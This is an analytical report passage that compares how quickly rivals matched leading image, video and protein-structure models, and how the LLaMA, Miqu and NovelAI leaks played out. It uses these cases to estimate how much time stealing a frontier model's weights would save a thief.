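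| Seedream 4.0 (ByteDance) | September 2025 | 1028 | Nano Banana Pro (1100) | 2 | Qwen-Image-2.1 (1035) | 12 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 1100 | GPT Image 1.5 (1105) | 1 | none yet | 10 so far |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 1171 | none yet | 5 so far | none yet | 5 so far |

When rivals did match a leading model, closed rivals took an average of 4.0 months and open-weight models took 11.2. The open-weight average is, if anything, too low, because it excludes the two leading models that no open-weight model had matched.

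How quickly rivals matched DALL-E 2 depends on which dates are compared. OpenAI announced the model on 6 April 2022, but admitted people from a waiting list and opened it to everyone only in September. The British company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion for anyone to download on 22 August, four and a half months after the announcement but before DALL-E 2 was open to everyone. Stable Diffusion was not as good, however. An improved version from October, Stable Diffusion 1.5, scores 87 points below DALL-E 2, which means that voters would choose it over DALL-E 2 38% of the time. Version 2.1 matched DALL-E 2 in December.

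For GPT-4o, the time an open-weight model took to catch up depends more on how ties are counted than on which release date is used. OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT in March 2025 and began selling it to developers in April as GPT Image 1, the version that voters scored. Black Forest Labs published the open-weight model FLUX.2 [dev] in November, and it scored within 10 points of GPT Image 1. At that gap, voters would pick FLUX.2 [dev] over GPT Image 1 49% of the time, so a thief would presumably have considered them equal. Counting FLUX.2 [dev] as a match cuts the time from 15 months to 8.

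Developers of closed models have sometimes answered each other's releases within weeks. Google released Nano Banana Pro on 20 November 2025, and OpenAI released its reply 26 days later, on 16 December, according to Fortune's *openai releases new image model* (2025). On LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), an independent site where users vote on models, OpenAI's best model had 1264 points that day and Google's had 1235. OpenAI must have done most of the work before Google's release, as with its quick answer to Gemini 3 Pro.

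GPT Image 2 has kept its lead longer. In August, Microsoft AI announced that MAI-Image-2.6 had overtaken the models of Google, Meta and xAI, but not OpenAI's (*MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*, 2026). OpenAI extended its lead in September with GPT Image 2.5. Chinese developers, who had briefly led with Seedream 4.0, were further behind. In late November, their best model on Arena (formerly LMArena) was ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, which entered in 11th place, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

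Developers' own tests make followers look faster than blind votes do. In September 2026, Alibaba said its small open-weight model Qwen-Image-2.1 beat Google's Nano Banana 2 (Martindale, 2026, *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*), but voters in blind comparisons put it 89 points behind.

Nvidia has the best claim to have matched GPT Image 2 with an open-weight model. On 25 November it published the weights of a 30-billion-parameter image model for non-commercial use. 凤凰网科技's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026) reports that Nvidia's system scored 86.0 on BizGenEval, an automatic test, against 83.2 for GPT Image 2. Nvidia's system also scored higher on four other tests and lower on two. If that counts as a match, it took seven months. But these are the best results of a larger system, and the published model is only one component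 of it.

Votes are also an imperfect measure, because the results depend on who votes and on which prompts. Duke University's *a new top banana* (2026) put GPT Image 2 more than 240 points ahead on Arena in April, the largest lead in that leaderboard's history, which means voters preferred it 80% of the time. In Artificial Analysis's September scores, it was only 47 points above Nano Banana 2, which means voters preferred it 57% of the time. Scores can also shift within a single site. On Artificial Analysis's mid-2026 scale, Nano Banana 2 was 25 points above Nvidia's open-weight Cosmos3, but by September the gap between nominally the same two models was 131 points. The waits in the table could therefore easily be off by several months.

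### Video

OpenAI showed Sora on 15 February 2024, in clips it had chosen, and released a faster version on 9 December. Rivals put similar products on sale in June, four months after the preview: Kling from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and Gen-3 Alpha and Dream Machine from the American companies Runway and Luma. Outsiders could not run Sora at the time, so nobody could say whether these products matched it.

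Once released, Sora turned out to be less far ahead than the clips had suggested. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* lists it at 1071 points in the February 2026 votes, only five more than Luma's Ray 2, which came out a month after Sora.

Open-weight models followed at these intervals:

| Leader | Date | Open-weight match | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-3 Alpha (Runway) | June 2024 | HunyuanVideo (Tencent), December 2024 | 6 | 60 judges |
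| Sora (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Wan 2.2 (Alibaba), July 2025 | 8 | blind votes |
| Veo 2 (Google) | December 2024 | HunyuanVideo 1.5 (Tencent), November 2025 | 11 | blind votes |
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | March 2026 | MiniMax H3, August 2026 | 5 | blind votes |

Tencent published HunyuanVideo six days before OpenAI released Sora. In the comparison behind the first row, described in *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap*, 60 people judged videos for 1,533 prompts. They preferred HunyuanVideo overall to Gen-3 and Luma's model, and liked its motion best, but thought Gen-3's pictures looked better. The comparison did not include Sora.

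Among the open-weight models ranked near Sora, Wan 2.2 was the earliest to beat it, by 59 points, though its predecessor, Wan 2.1, may have matched Sora when it came out in February 2025. Wan 2.2 came out 17 months after OpenAI previewed Sora. A thief who copied Sora on the day of the preview and took a month to set it up could have used it for 16 months before Wan 2.2 came out. With the same setup time, a theft on the day of Sora's release would have given the thief less than seven months. The 16-month figure assumes that the previewed model was as good as the faster version OpenAI eventually sold.

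By spring 2026 the leading video models were Chinese. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Seedance 2.0 narrowly led Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 on Arena, while OpenAI was retreating from video. Both Chinese models were closed, and open-weight models looked far behind in June. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* gave both leaders 1211 points and the best open-weight model, LTX-2.3 from Lightricks, 976. With that gap, voters would have chosen LTX-2.3 over either leader about one time in five. It also trailed OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, released the previous September, which scored 1072.

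A single release, MiniMax's H3, nearly closed the gap between open and closed video models. MiniMax announced H3 on 31 July and put the weights online on 3 August, according to 智东西's *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026). In August, H3 scored 1184 and Seedance 2.0 scored 1191 on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, where models animate a still picture. The difference was within the margin of error. By October, H3 was nominally first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* with 1140, in a statistical tie with newer closed models from Black Forest Labs, ByteDance, Google and Alibaba.

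However, H3 may not match Seedance on every kind of video, and Arena's voters rank the models differently. 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 were sixth and seventh on Arena in mid-November, so matching Seedance did not mean matching the leader.

The five-month wait also depends on MiniMax's decision to publish H3. In November, H3 has 1159 points on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. Pika's H3 Flex, which judging by its name builds on H3, is second, and the next family of models, LTX-2.5, is 220 points behind H3. If MiniMax had kept H3 closed, there would probably still have been no free equivalent of Seedance 2.0. The lag for GPT-5 did not depend on a single company in this way.

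### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years, researchers test prediction programs in a competition called CASP, using proteins whose structures nobody has yet published. One of the competition's main scores is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

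where P_d is the percentage of amino acids that the program places within d ångströms of their true position. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the November 2020 competition with an average score of 85.1. The previous competition's best score was 65.7, according to *Exploiting Structural Modelling Tools to Explore Host-Translocated Effector Proteins*. DeepMind outlined its method at the conference but published no paper or code.

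A largely academic team led from the University of Washington explored what could be done with the outline. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five ideas the team took from the talk, including letting the program refine atomic coordinates directly and training the entire system from sequence to structure in one piece. The team tried many ways of connecting the parts. Their final program, RoseTTAFold, works on the sequence, the distances between amino acids and the three-dimensional coordinates at once, passing information among them throughout, which AlphaFold 2 did not do.

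RoseTTAFold entered a continuous public test on 15 May 2021, five and a half months after CASP. It beat every other server on 69 medium and hard proteins, though AlphaFold 2 did not take part. On the CASP proteins, RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but clearly more accurate than the other entrants. Baek and colleagues suspected that their hardware partly explained the gap, because memory limits had forced them to train on fragments totalling 260 amino acids. DeepMind had also used several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one gaming graphics card, after a search that took an hour and a half.

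The shortfall did not always matter. Baek and colleagues used RoseTTAFold's predictions to work out the structures from four sets of X-ray data that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Predictions from the team's previous program were not good enough to do this.

Rivals had no full equal to AlphaFold 2 until 15 July 2021, when DeepMind published the model's method, code and weights on the same day that the RoseTTAFold paper appeared. A thief who had copied AlphaFold 2 at the CASP conference would have gained at most seven and a half months before DeepMind released it. In June 2022, 19 months after CASP, a separate group released OpenFold, which it had trained from scratch to about the same accuracy. By then nobody needed a substitute just to predict structures, and OpenFold's main attraction was its training code, which DeepMind had not published for AlphaFold 2.

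### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind put more restrictions on the next version, AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind published a detailed paper on 8 May 2024 but offered the model only through a website with limits on its use. In November it released the code and let academics apply for the weights. Access still required DeepMind's approval in October 2026, and *Blitz* (2026), a paper on speeding up such models, withholds its modified version of AlphaFold 3 for that reason.

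Three teams rebuilt the model from the paper, and *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) compares their versions on the same tests. Scores in the middle columns run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the share of small molecules that each model placed successfully.

| Model | Developer | Release | Months after AlphaFold 3 | Within proteins | Between proteins | Protein and small molecule | Molecules placed |
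|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 | 0.837 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 69% |
| Boltz-1 | MIT researchers | November 2024 | 6 | 0.840 | 0.500 | 0.493 | 72% |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 | 8 | 0.830 | 0.516 | 0.510 | 80% |

The three models are nearly equal on proteins, but each new one handles small molecules better than the last. It is therefore doubtful that Chai-1 had fully caught up after four months, although Chai Discovery reported a 77% success rate on PoseBusters, a test of predicting how drug molecules bind to proteins, against 76% for AlphaFold 3.

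ByteDance's own later claims point to a longer wait. In December 2025 it published *SeedFold* (2025), which describes a model that beat AlphaFold 3 on most of the protein tasks in the FoldBench benchmark. One of the model's two versions was better than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, and the other did well with small molecules. In February 2026, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), ByteDance released Protenix-v1 and called it the first open model to beat AlphaFold 3 across varied benchmarks with the same model size, training data cut-off date and computing budget for each prediction.

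By that standard, the match took 21 months. The standard is stricter than a thief's would be, since a thief who only wants accurate predictions does not care whether a rival used newer data or a bigger model. For most purposes, a match probably took 4 to 20 months, depending on the kind of molecule.

It is harder to tell whether rivals have matched the newest proprietary systems. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind, announced a drug design system called IsoDDE in February 2026 and said it was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult set of proteins and drug molecules. It kept the model and the details of the method secret, so outsiders cannot tell when they have matched it. ByteDance also has a closed model, AlphaRank, which predicts how strongly a drug binds to a protein. Its design is very similar to that of Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1 that anyone can download,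 but ByteDance has published too little to show which is better.

### Why low cost does not mean a short wait

Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. Protein models are also small. Protenix-v1 has 368 million weights, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 1,800 times as many. A university or start-up can afford to attempt models like these, so more groups can try to match them.

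Low cost does not shorten the wait much once somebody is trying, though. Open-weight image models took longer to catch up than language models did, even though they cost less. One reason is that the companies best able to match the leader often chose not to publish their weights. Alibaba released Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro (1088 points) in July 2026 but kept it closed, then in September published the weights of the weaker Qwen-Image-2.1 (1035). ByteDance keeps its Seedream models closed. By contrast, Chinese companies have published many of their best language models. Much of the 11-month average for image models may therefore be due to companies withholding weights rather than being unable to match the leader sooner.

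Recent image models may also be harder to copy. Duke University's article says that GPT Image 2 uses the reasoning of a GPT-5 model to plan a layout before drawing. A rival would need a strong language model as well as a good image model. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Midjourney v6 was an ordinary image model and still went 14 months without an open-weight match.

Public data helped followers most in protein research. The Protein Data Bank is a free archive of structures that laboratories have determined by experiment, and both DeepMind and its rivals trained on it. *SeedFold*'s developers used 180,540 of these structures. They added more than 26 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, taking some from a public database and generating the rest with AlphaFold 2's published weights. DeepMind permitted this distillation, which gave them 147 times as many examples as the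 experiments had.

No comparable archive exists for video. Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou each own a large video-sharing service, and these collections of video could help explain why they have been among the leaders. But MiniMax matched them without owning a service of that size, so owning such a collection is evidently not essential.

Followers also had very different amounts of information to work from. The method behind Stable Diffusion was public in December 2021, four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, so its developers were not reacting to DALL-E 2. The RoseTTAFold team had the outline of a talk, while the teams that copied AlphaFold 3 had a full paper. Those teams published their first version in four months, while the RoseTTAFold paper took seven and a half. Two cases are too few to show that having a full paper made the difference, especially since the later teams could also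 build on AlphaFold 2's code.

Finally, a protein team can tell whether a change to its program worked by comparing predictions with known structures. An image or video developer has to collect votes or rely on an automatic score that may not match the votes. A clear test should speed up research, but it also reveals small gaps, like the one between Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3, that voters might have missed.

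### What carries over to language models

Even where training is cheap, the quickest followers that started from a leader's published design needed four months. This weakens the explanation that language models take months to match mainly because of the cost of a huge training run, since developers need time to work out a method and test it at any scale.

The short waits in protein research are weak evidence of how long a language model's lead can last when few others can afford to compete. A dozen university groups could try to rebuild AlphaFold 3, but hardly any could train a rival to Claude Fable 5.2. The short waits also don't show that rivals would soon match a secret language model, because DeepMind told its rivals a great deal about both of its protein models.

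Preference votes and capability tests also measure different things. Once two image models both draw convincing hands and legible text, many voters will see no difference, so a follower can tie with the leader in votes without having all of its skills. RoseTTAFold was useful for solving crystal structures even though it was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. In hacking, though, a small deficit can be decisive. Kimi K3, for example, did well on general tests but never achieved the most serious kind of attack on Chrome.

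## What changed when the LLaMA and Miqu weights leaked?

The rivals described so far had to catch up without the leader's weights, but outsiders have twice obtained the weights of a strong language model. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and a Mistral model nicknamed Miqu leaked in January 2024. Hobbyists and academics built on both within weeks. Openly licensed models overtook LLaMA about four and a half months after its leak and Miqu less than three months after its own, and neither leak visibly helped anyone reach the frontier.

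### LLaMA's first week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes a noncommercial licence and case-by-case access for researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Anyone could read the paper and the code, but only approved applicants could download the weights.

On 3 March, someone posted a download link for LLaMA on the message board 4chan, and copies quickly spread. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA was then the most powerful publicly available language model. Fortune (2023) quoted Vice as calling this the first leak of a major tech company's proprietary AI model, and reported that Meta did not intend to stop sharing its research.

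LLaMA was well behind the frontier, however. Its largest version scored 63.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, according to *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, both from spring 2022, had scored 67.5% and 69.3%. Eleven days after the leak, OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 86.4%.

LLaMA was attractive because it could do a lot for its size. The 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times as large, on most benchmarks, and ran on a single graphics chip.

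### Who needed the leak?

Georgi Gerganov published *llama.cpp* (Gerganov, 2023) on 10 March, a week after the leak. The program runs LLaMA on a laptop's ordinary processor. Gerganov told the podcast Changelog that writing it took roughly an evening, because earlier projects had produced the compression method and most of the code.

The compression, called quantization, stores each weight less precisely. Meta's files used 16 bits per weight. llama.cpp takes the weights in small groups and stores one scale s for each group and a whole number n for each weight, so that

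weight ≈ s × n

The number n has only 16 possible values, so it takes 4 bits, and the scales bring the average to about 5 bits per weight. The smallest LLaMA has 6.7 billion weights and shrinks from 13.4 gigabytes to about 4. In *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*, the programmer Willison (2023) found the same size on a laptop. The largest LLaMA shrinks to about 40 gigabytes, small enough for an expensive MacBook. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat.

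Other people soon ran the smallest model on much weaker machines. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* lists it running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, at ten seconds per token on 11 March, and on a phone two days later.

Gerganov could have written llama.cpp without the leak, since Meta had published LLaMA's design, and researchers approved by Meta had weights to test the program on. When the podcast's hosts asked about Meta's terms of access, Gerganov answered, "I submitted a form, but…", and did not finish the sentence. Most people who used the program at home did not have Meta's approval and presumably ran the leaked weights.

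Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that follows instructions, on 13 March. They probably didn't need the leak, since Meta meant to approve academics like them for access. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) thank Meta for releasing LLaMA and mention asking the company for guidance before publishing their own weights, but they don't state how they got the model. Stanford later published Alpaca as a "weight diff", a file of the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, which is useless without LLaMA.

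Students and professors at UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and UC San Diego released Vicuna on 30 March. They too would have qualified for access to LLaMA, but LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) also does not state where the weights came from.

So the two best-known models built on LLaMA would probably have appeared anyway. The leak let people outside universities run them and make their own. One such person, Eric Wang, wrote a program that repeated Alpaca's training within hours on a single gaming card. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W alone and trains two thin tables of numbers, A and B, to add to them:

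new weights = W + B × A

A typical table of weights in the smallest LLaMA has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. People could also share the small files containing A and B without distributing Meta's weights.

### ChatGPT for $300?

The developers of Alpaca and Vicuna both distilled OpenAI's models, and reported results that seemed astonishing for the money:

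| | Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Size of LLaMA used | 7 billion | 13 billion |
| Training examples | 52,000 answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online |
| Cost | under $600, mostly for the answers | about $300, for training only |
| Chip-hours of fine-tuning | 24 | about 190 |
| Chip-hours Meta spent on the LLaMA version | 82,432 | 135,168 |
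| Claimed quality | won 90 comparisons with text-davinci-003 and lost 89 | 92% of ChatGPT's total score |
| Judge | the five student authors | GPT-4 |

Fine-tuning Alpaca was cheap because Meta had already trained the underlying LLaMA model, which took about 3,400 times as many chip-hours. At the price per chip-hour that Alpaca's developers paid, Meta's training would have cost up to $340,000.

Both evaluations were weak. Alpaca's developers compared the models' short answers to everyday requests, such as writing an email, and acknowledged that the test was limited. LMSYS called its method "non-scientific" and found that GPT-4 was a poor judge of programming and maths answers. GPT-4 rated Vicuna at least as good as ChatGPT on only 45% of questions.

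The results nevertheless impressed Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. In early April, according to Fortune (2023), he circulated an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. After someone shared the memo on a public chat server, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, though they disagreed with it.

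Sernau wrote in the memo that hobbyists with $100 and 13 billion parameters were doing things that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. Because LoRA updates are cheap and can be stacked, he expected many small improvements to overtake any giant model that a company had to retrain from scratch. He also predicted that open models would eventually surpass OpenAI's. The memo's timeline makes progress look a little faster than it was, because it dates Vicuna 11 days before the project announced it.

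Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepted that the memo was real but rejected its conclusions. The same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) directly tested the memo's central evidence in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

At first the copies looked excellent. Paid raters, who did not know which model had written which answer, judged about 70% of the answers from the best copy to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Then Gudibande and colleagues gave the models questions with known answers. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge:

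| Model | Before imitation | After general ChatGPT conversations | After ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

Training the models to copy ChatGPT's conversations made them worse at facts, but they did pick up its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without this training did so 13% of the time and the best copy 81%, nearly as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expert knowledge or much time easily mistook this style for accuracy.

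Imitating one narrow skill worked much better and closed nearly two thirds of the 13-billion-weight model's gap to ChatGPT on factual questions. But using a larger base model improved general ability more than adding imitation data did. Gudibande and colleagues therefore advised developers of open models to build better base models.

The finding makes the weights more valuable to a thief relative to a collection of the model's answers, because the weights include the model's base abilities. It is less informative about distillation in 2026, because the experiment used small models, simple fine-tuning and answers without hidden reasoning. The amount of text that Alibaba allegedly collected from Claude would also be at least 10,000 times larger than the amount used in the experiment.

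### How long did LLaMA's advantage last?

Openly licensed models replaced LLaMA one size at a time, but the first candidates were not good enough. Willison noted that by 16 March BLOOMZ, a 7-billion-weight model licensed for limited commercial use, was also running on a laptop. But Touvron and colleagues had already judged that its parent model, BLOOM, did not match the best models. On 28 March the chip company Cerebras published models it had trained from scratch, and Sernau concluded that hobbyists no longer depended on LLaMA. But the largest Cerebras model, with 13 billion weights, was trained on only about a quarter as much text as the LLaMA model of the same size.

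Better substitutes took until the summer:

| Leaked model | MMLU | Openly licensed substitute | MMLU | Available | Months after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 33B | 57.8% | Falcon-40B (Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi) | 55.4% | late May 2023 | almost 3 |
| LLaMA 7B and 13B | 35.1% and 46.9% | OpenLLaMA (Berkeley) | close on its developers' own mix of tests | June 2023 | over 3 |
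| LLaMA 65B | 63.4% | Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 68.9% | 18 July 2023 | 4.5 |

Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu trained OpenLLaMA from scratch to replace LLaMA, using public data and Meta's published recipe. They had also co-written the imitation study and were following its advice.

The largest LLaMA model kept its advantage longest. Llama 2 ended that advantage for nearly everyone, because Llama 2 was better at every size and Meta let most companies use it commercially. The Vicuna team also moved to Llama 2 in August.

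The set-up delay in the formula for time saved was at most a week, even for people with only a laptop. The leak therefore gave the public about 4.3 extra months with the largest model. Approved researchers and companies that respected the licence gained nothing from it.

The 4.5-month figure depends on Meta, which supplied both the leaked model and its replacement. Excluding Meta's models, the first openly available model to beat the largest LLaMA was probably Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, six months after the leak. Meta had started training Llama 2 in January, before LLaMA leaked, so the leak cannot be why Meta built it. The leak may have influenced Meta's decision to publish the weights, since Meta had less to lose by publishing a new model when its previous one was already circulating freely, but outsiders cannot separate this from Meta's other motives.

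The tools lasted much longer than the model. Developers extended llama.cpp to run hundreds of other models. Willison (2026) reports that ggml.ai, the company Gerganov founded around llama.cpp, joined the AI platform Hugging Face in February 2026 to secure its future.

There is little evidence that the LLaMA leak caused harm. In a June 2023 letter to Meta (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that LLaMA would now always be available to criminals and asked how the company had assessed that risk. The misuse they cited included automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also noted that LLaMA would write a begging message in the name of someone's son, which ChatGPT refused. A more capable model might have caused more trouble in the same four months.

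### Miqu

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users guessed from its prompt format that it came from Mistral. A few days later, VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had confirmed this, saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a quantized copy of an old model. Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to remove the upload, and only suggested that the poster consider crediting Mistral.

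Miqu was better than most models that anyone could download. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* describes early tests by users. In most of them, Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, and in one it lost only to GPT-4. Some tests put this old model ahead of Mistral Medium, the company's best paid model, which suggests that the tests were not very reliable. XAGI Labs' *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint* gives Miqu's scores as 74 on MMLU and 84.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding.

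Miqu's MMLU score of 74% was 12 points below what GPT-4 had achieved ten months earlier. It was also below the 77% that Alibaba reported when it released the open-weights model Qwen-72B in November 2023. People valued Miqu mostly for following instructions and writing well, which MMLU does not measure.

Miqu, the second leak, was easy to run because its files were already in llama.cpp's format. Fine-tuning it was harder because the usual training tools require uncompressed weights. Within days another user had converted the weights to an uncompressed format, though this could not restore the detail lost in compression. Hobbyists then made variants such as Senku-70B, which they trained further on public instruction data, and Midnight Miqu, which blended Miqu with another model and was popular for writing fiction.

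Meta released Llama 3 70B on 18 April 2024, 2.7 months after the Miqu leak, and reported 82% on MMLU for the instruction-tuned version. Willison (2024) considered it the best openly licensed model at the time, and users' votes placed it joint fifth among all models, behind only Claude 3 Opus and several versions of GPT-4. Anyone who relied on Miqu could now download a better model and use it legally. Mistral had already put its much stronger Mistral Large on sale in February.

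### A break-in at NovelAI

Someone with access to LLaMA, or someone who got a copy from such a person, presumably leaked it, and a customer's employee leaked Miqu. Neither leak resulted from a break-in at the developer. NovelAI, a small American company that sells AI-written stories and AI-made pictures, did have a break-in in October 2022. It confirmed that an intruder had accessed its code repositories and taken proprietary software, and its image models circulated along with the code.

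NovelAI's models drew anime-style pictures, and its service had launched only days before the theft. Hobbyists could run the models almost immediately because NovelAI had built them by further training Stable Diffusion, whose weights had been public since August. The theft therefore saved hobbyists only NovelAI's extra training. Nobody seems to have measured how long an equally good free model would have taken to appear.

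### Did the leaks speed up anyone who mattered?

No developer visibly moved closer to GPT-4 because of LLaMA or Miqu. The open-weight models that matched GPT-4 more than a year later came from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. Each had trained its own base models, an approach Sernau had expected to lose. Companies with better models had no use for the leaked ones. They did learn from LLaMA, such as the benefit of training a small model on far more text than usual, but those lessons were in Meta's paper.

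This is weak evidence about stealing a frontier model, since a rival can learn much more from a model that is better than its own. Because the leak was public, thousands of people shared the work of getting LLaMA to run. The week it took is therefore a poor guide to how long a thief would need when working in secret with a much larger model and no published code. Public leaks also give nobody an advantage over others with the same model, whereas a secret thief could have been the only outsider with a copy.

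Miqu's origin shows more about what a capable rival can do with a model's weights. Mensch explained that Mistral had made Miqu by retraining Llama 2 so that it could quickly offer something to its first customers. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and Mistral finished the retraining on 27 September, the day it released Mistral 7B. In at most ten weeks, a five-month-old company turned a published model that scored 68.9% on MMLU into one that scored about 74%.

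Mistral's founders included two people who had helped create LLaMA, so few others could have done it as fast. The comparison is also rough, because the 74 comes from outsiders' tests of a compressed copy, and Mistral has not disclosed how much computing power it used. But Mistral spent the ten weeks improving a base model it did not have to train. A rival with a similar team could do the same with stolen weights, and by the time others had matched the original, it would have a better model than the one it took.

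## Can observed lags tell us what would happen without a theft?

Open-weight developers have recently taken about seven months to match a frontier model. They did it with the chips, training data and access to American models that they had at the time, and every model they matched had already been released publicly. Using seven months in the formula for time saved assumes that the thief would face the same conditions. Most of the ways those conditions could differ would make seven months too short an estimate.

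### Do past lags already include theft?

Suppose a follower secretly copied some of a leader's training methods and matched its model in seven months instead of ten. An analyst who assumed that catching up takes seven months without theft would underestimate by three months how much time a later theft would save. The more theft had shortened past lags, the less valuable another theft would seem.

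The think tank CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage, distillation and efforts to obtain more chips among the ways China's government and developers try to get around American chip controls. Espionage is the hardest of these to measure because successful spies keep their work secret. Chips are easier to trace. For example, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, mentions federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China.

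tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a December post on the forum LessWrong, divide the capabilities of Chinese models into two parts. Homegrown capabilities come from China's own chips, researchers and data. US-derived capabilities come from smuggled chips, distillation, bought practice environments for reinforcement learning, espionage, researchers who return from the United States, and the use of American models as research tools.

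They are writing for people who want American companies to slow down and leave more time for safety work, even without an agreement with China. They argue that the important question for this purpose is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. A follower that relied on US-derived capabilities would slow down too, while one that had developed most of its capabilities itself could catch up. They focus on distillation because it plausibly has a large influence and is relatively easy to address.

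Preventing one theft does not slow the leader down or stop the thief from catching up in other ways. If the thief would otherwise have kept distilling the leader's models and renting foreign chips, the right baseline is a lag observed while followers could do both. That lag is too short only if some of those options have closed by the time of the theft. Suppose followers need seven months to catch up with distillation and ten without it, and setting up a stolen model takes a month. A theft on release day then saves the thief six months if distillation is still possible and nine if it is not.

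In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that American models were at least several months ahead, and that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and cut off access to smuggled chips and foreign data centres. If that estimate is right, a seven-month lag would understate by 5 to 17 months how far behind a thief without these routes would be if it stole nothing.

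But the paper gives no calculation for the figure. Part of the longer lead would come from a growing gap in chips, not from closing the routes that shortened past lags. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest in a high estimate.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from inside the AI company Zyphra, disputes that Chinese developers depend on distillation. It argues that they could pay experts in China for training examples of the same quality, but prefer to distil because it is far cheaper and less trouble. Like Lambert, the post credits reinforcement learning with the large gains. If that is right, ending distillation would do more to raise followers' costs than to lengthen their lag. Zyphra has an interest too, because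 it distils other models itself, and the post's argument does not apply to chips.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

The usual lag starts on the day of release, but a thief inside a leader's network can copy a model as soon as it exists. For a few models, the time in between is public:

| Model | Already existed on | Wider access | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | early August 2022 (end of training) | 14 March 2023 (public) | 7.2 |
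| o3 | 20 December 2024 (announcement) | 16 April 2025 (public) | 3.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (in use by staff) | 7 April 2026 (selected partners) | 1.4 |

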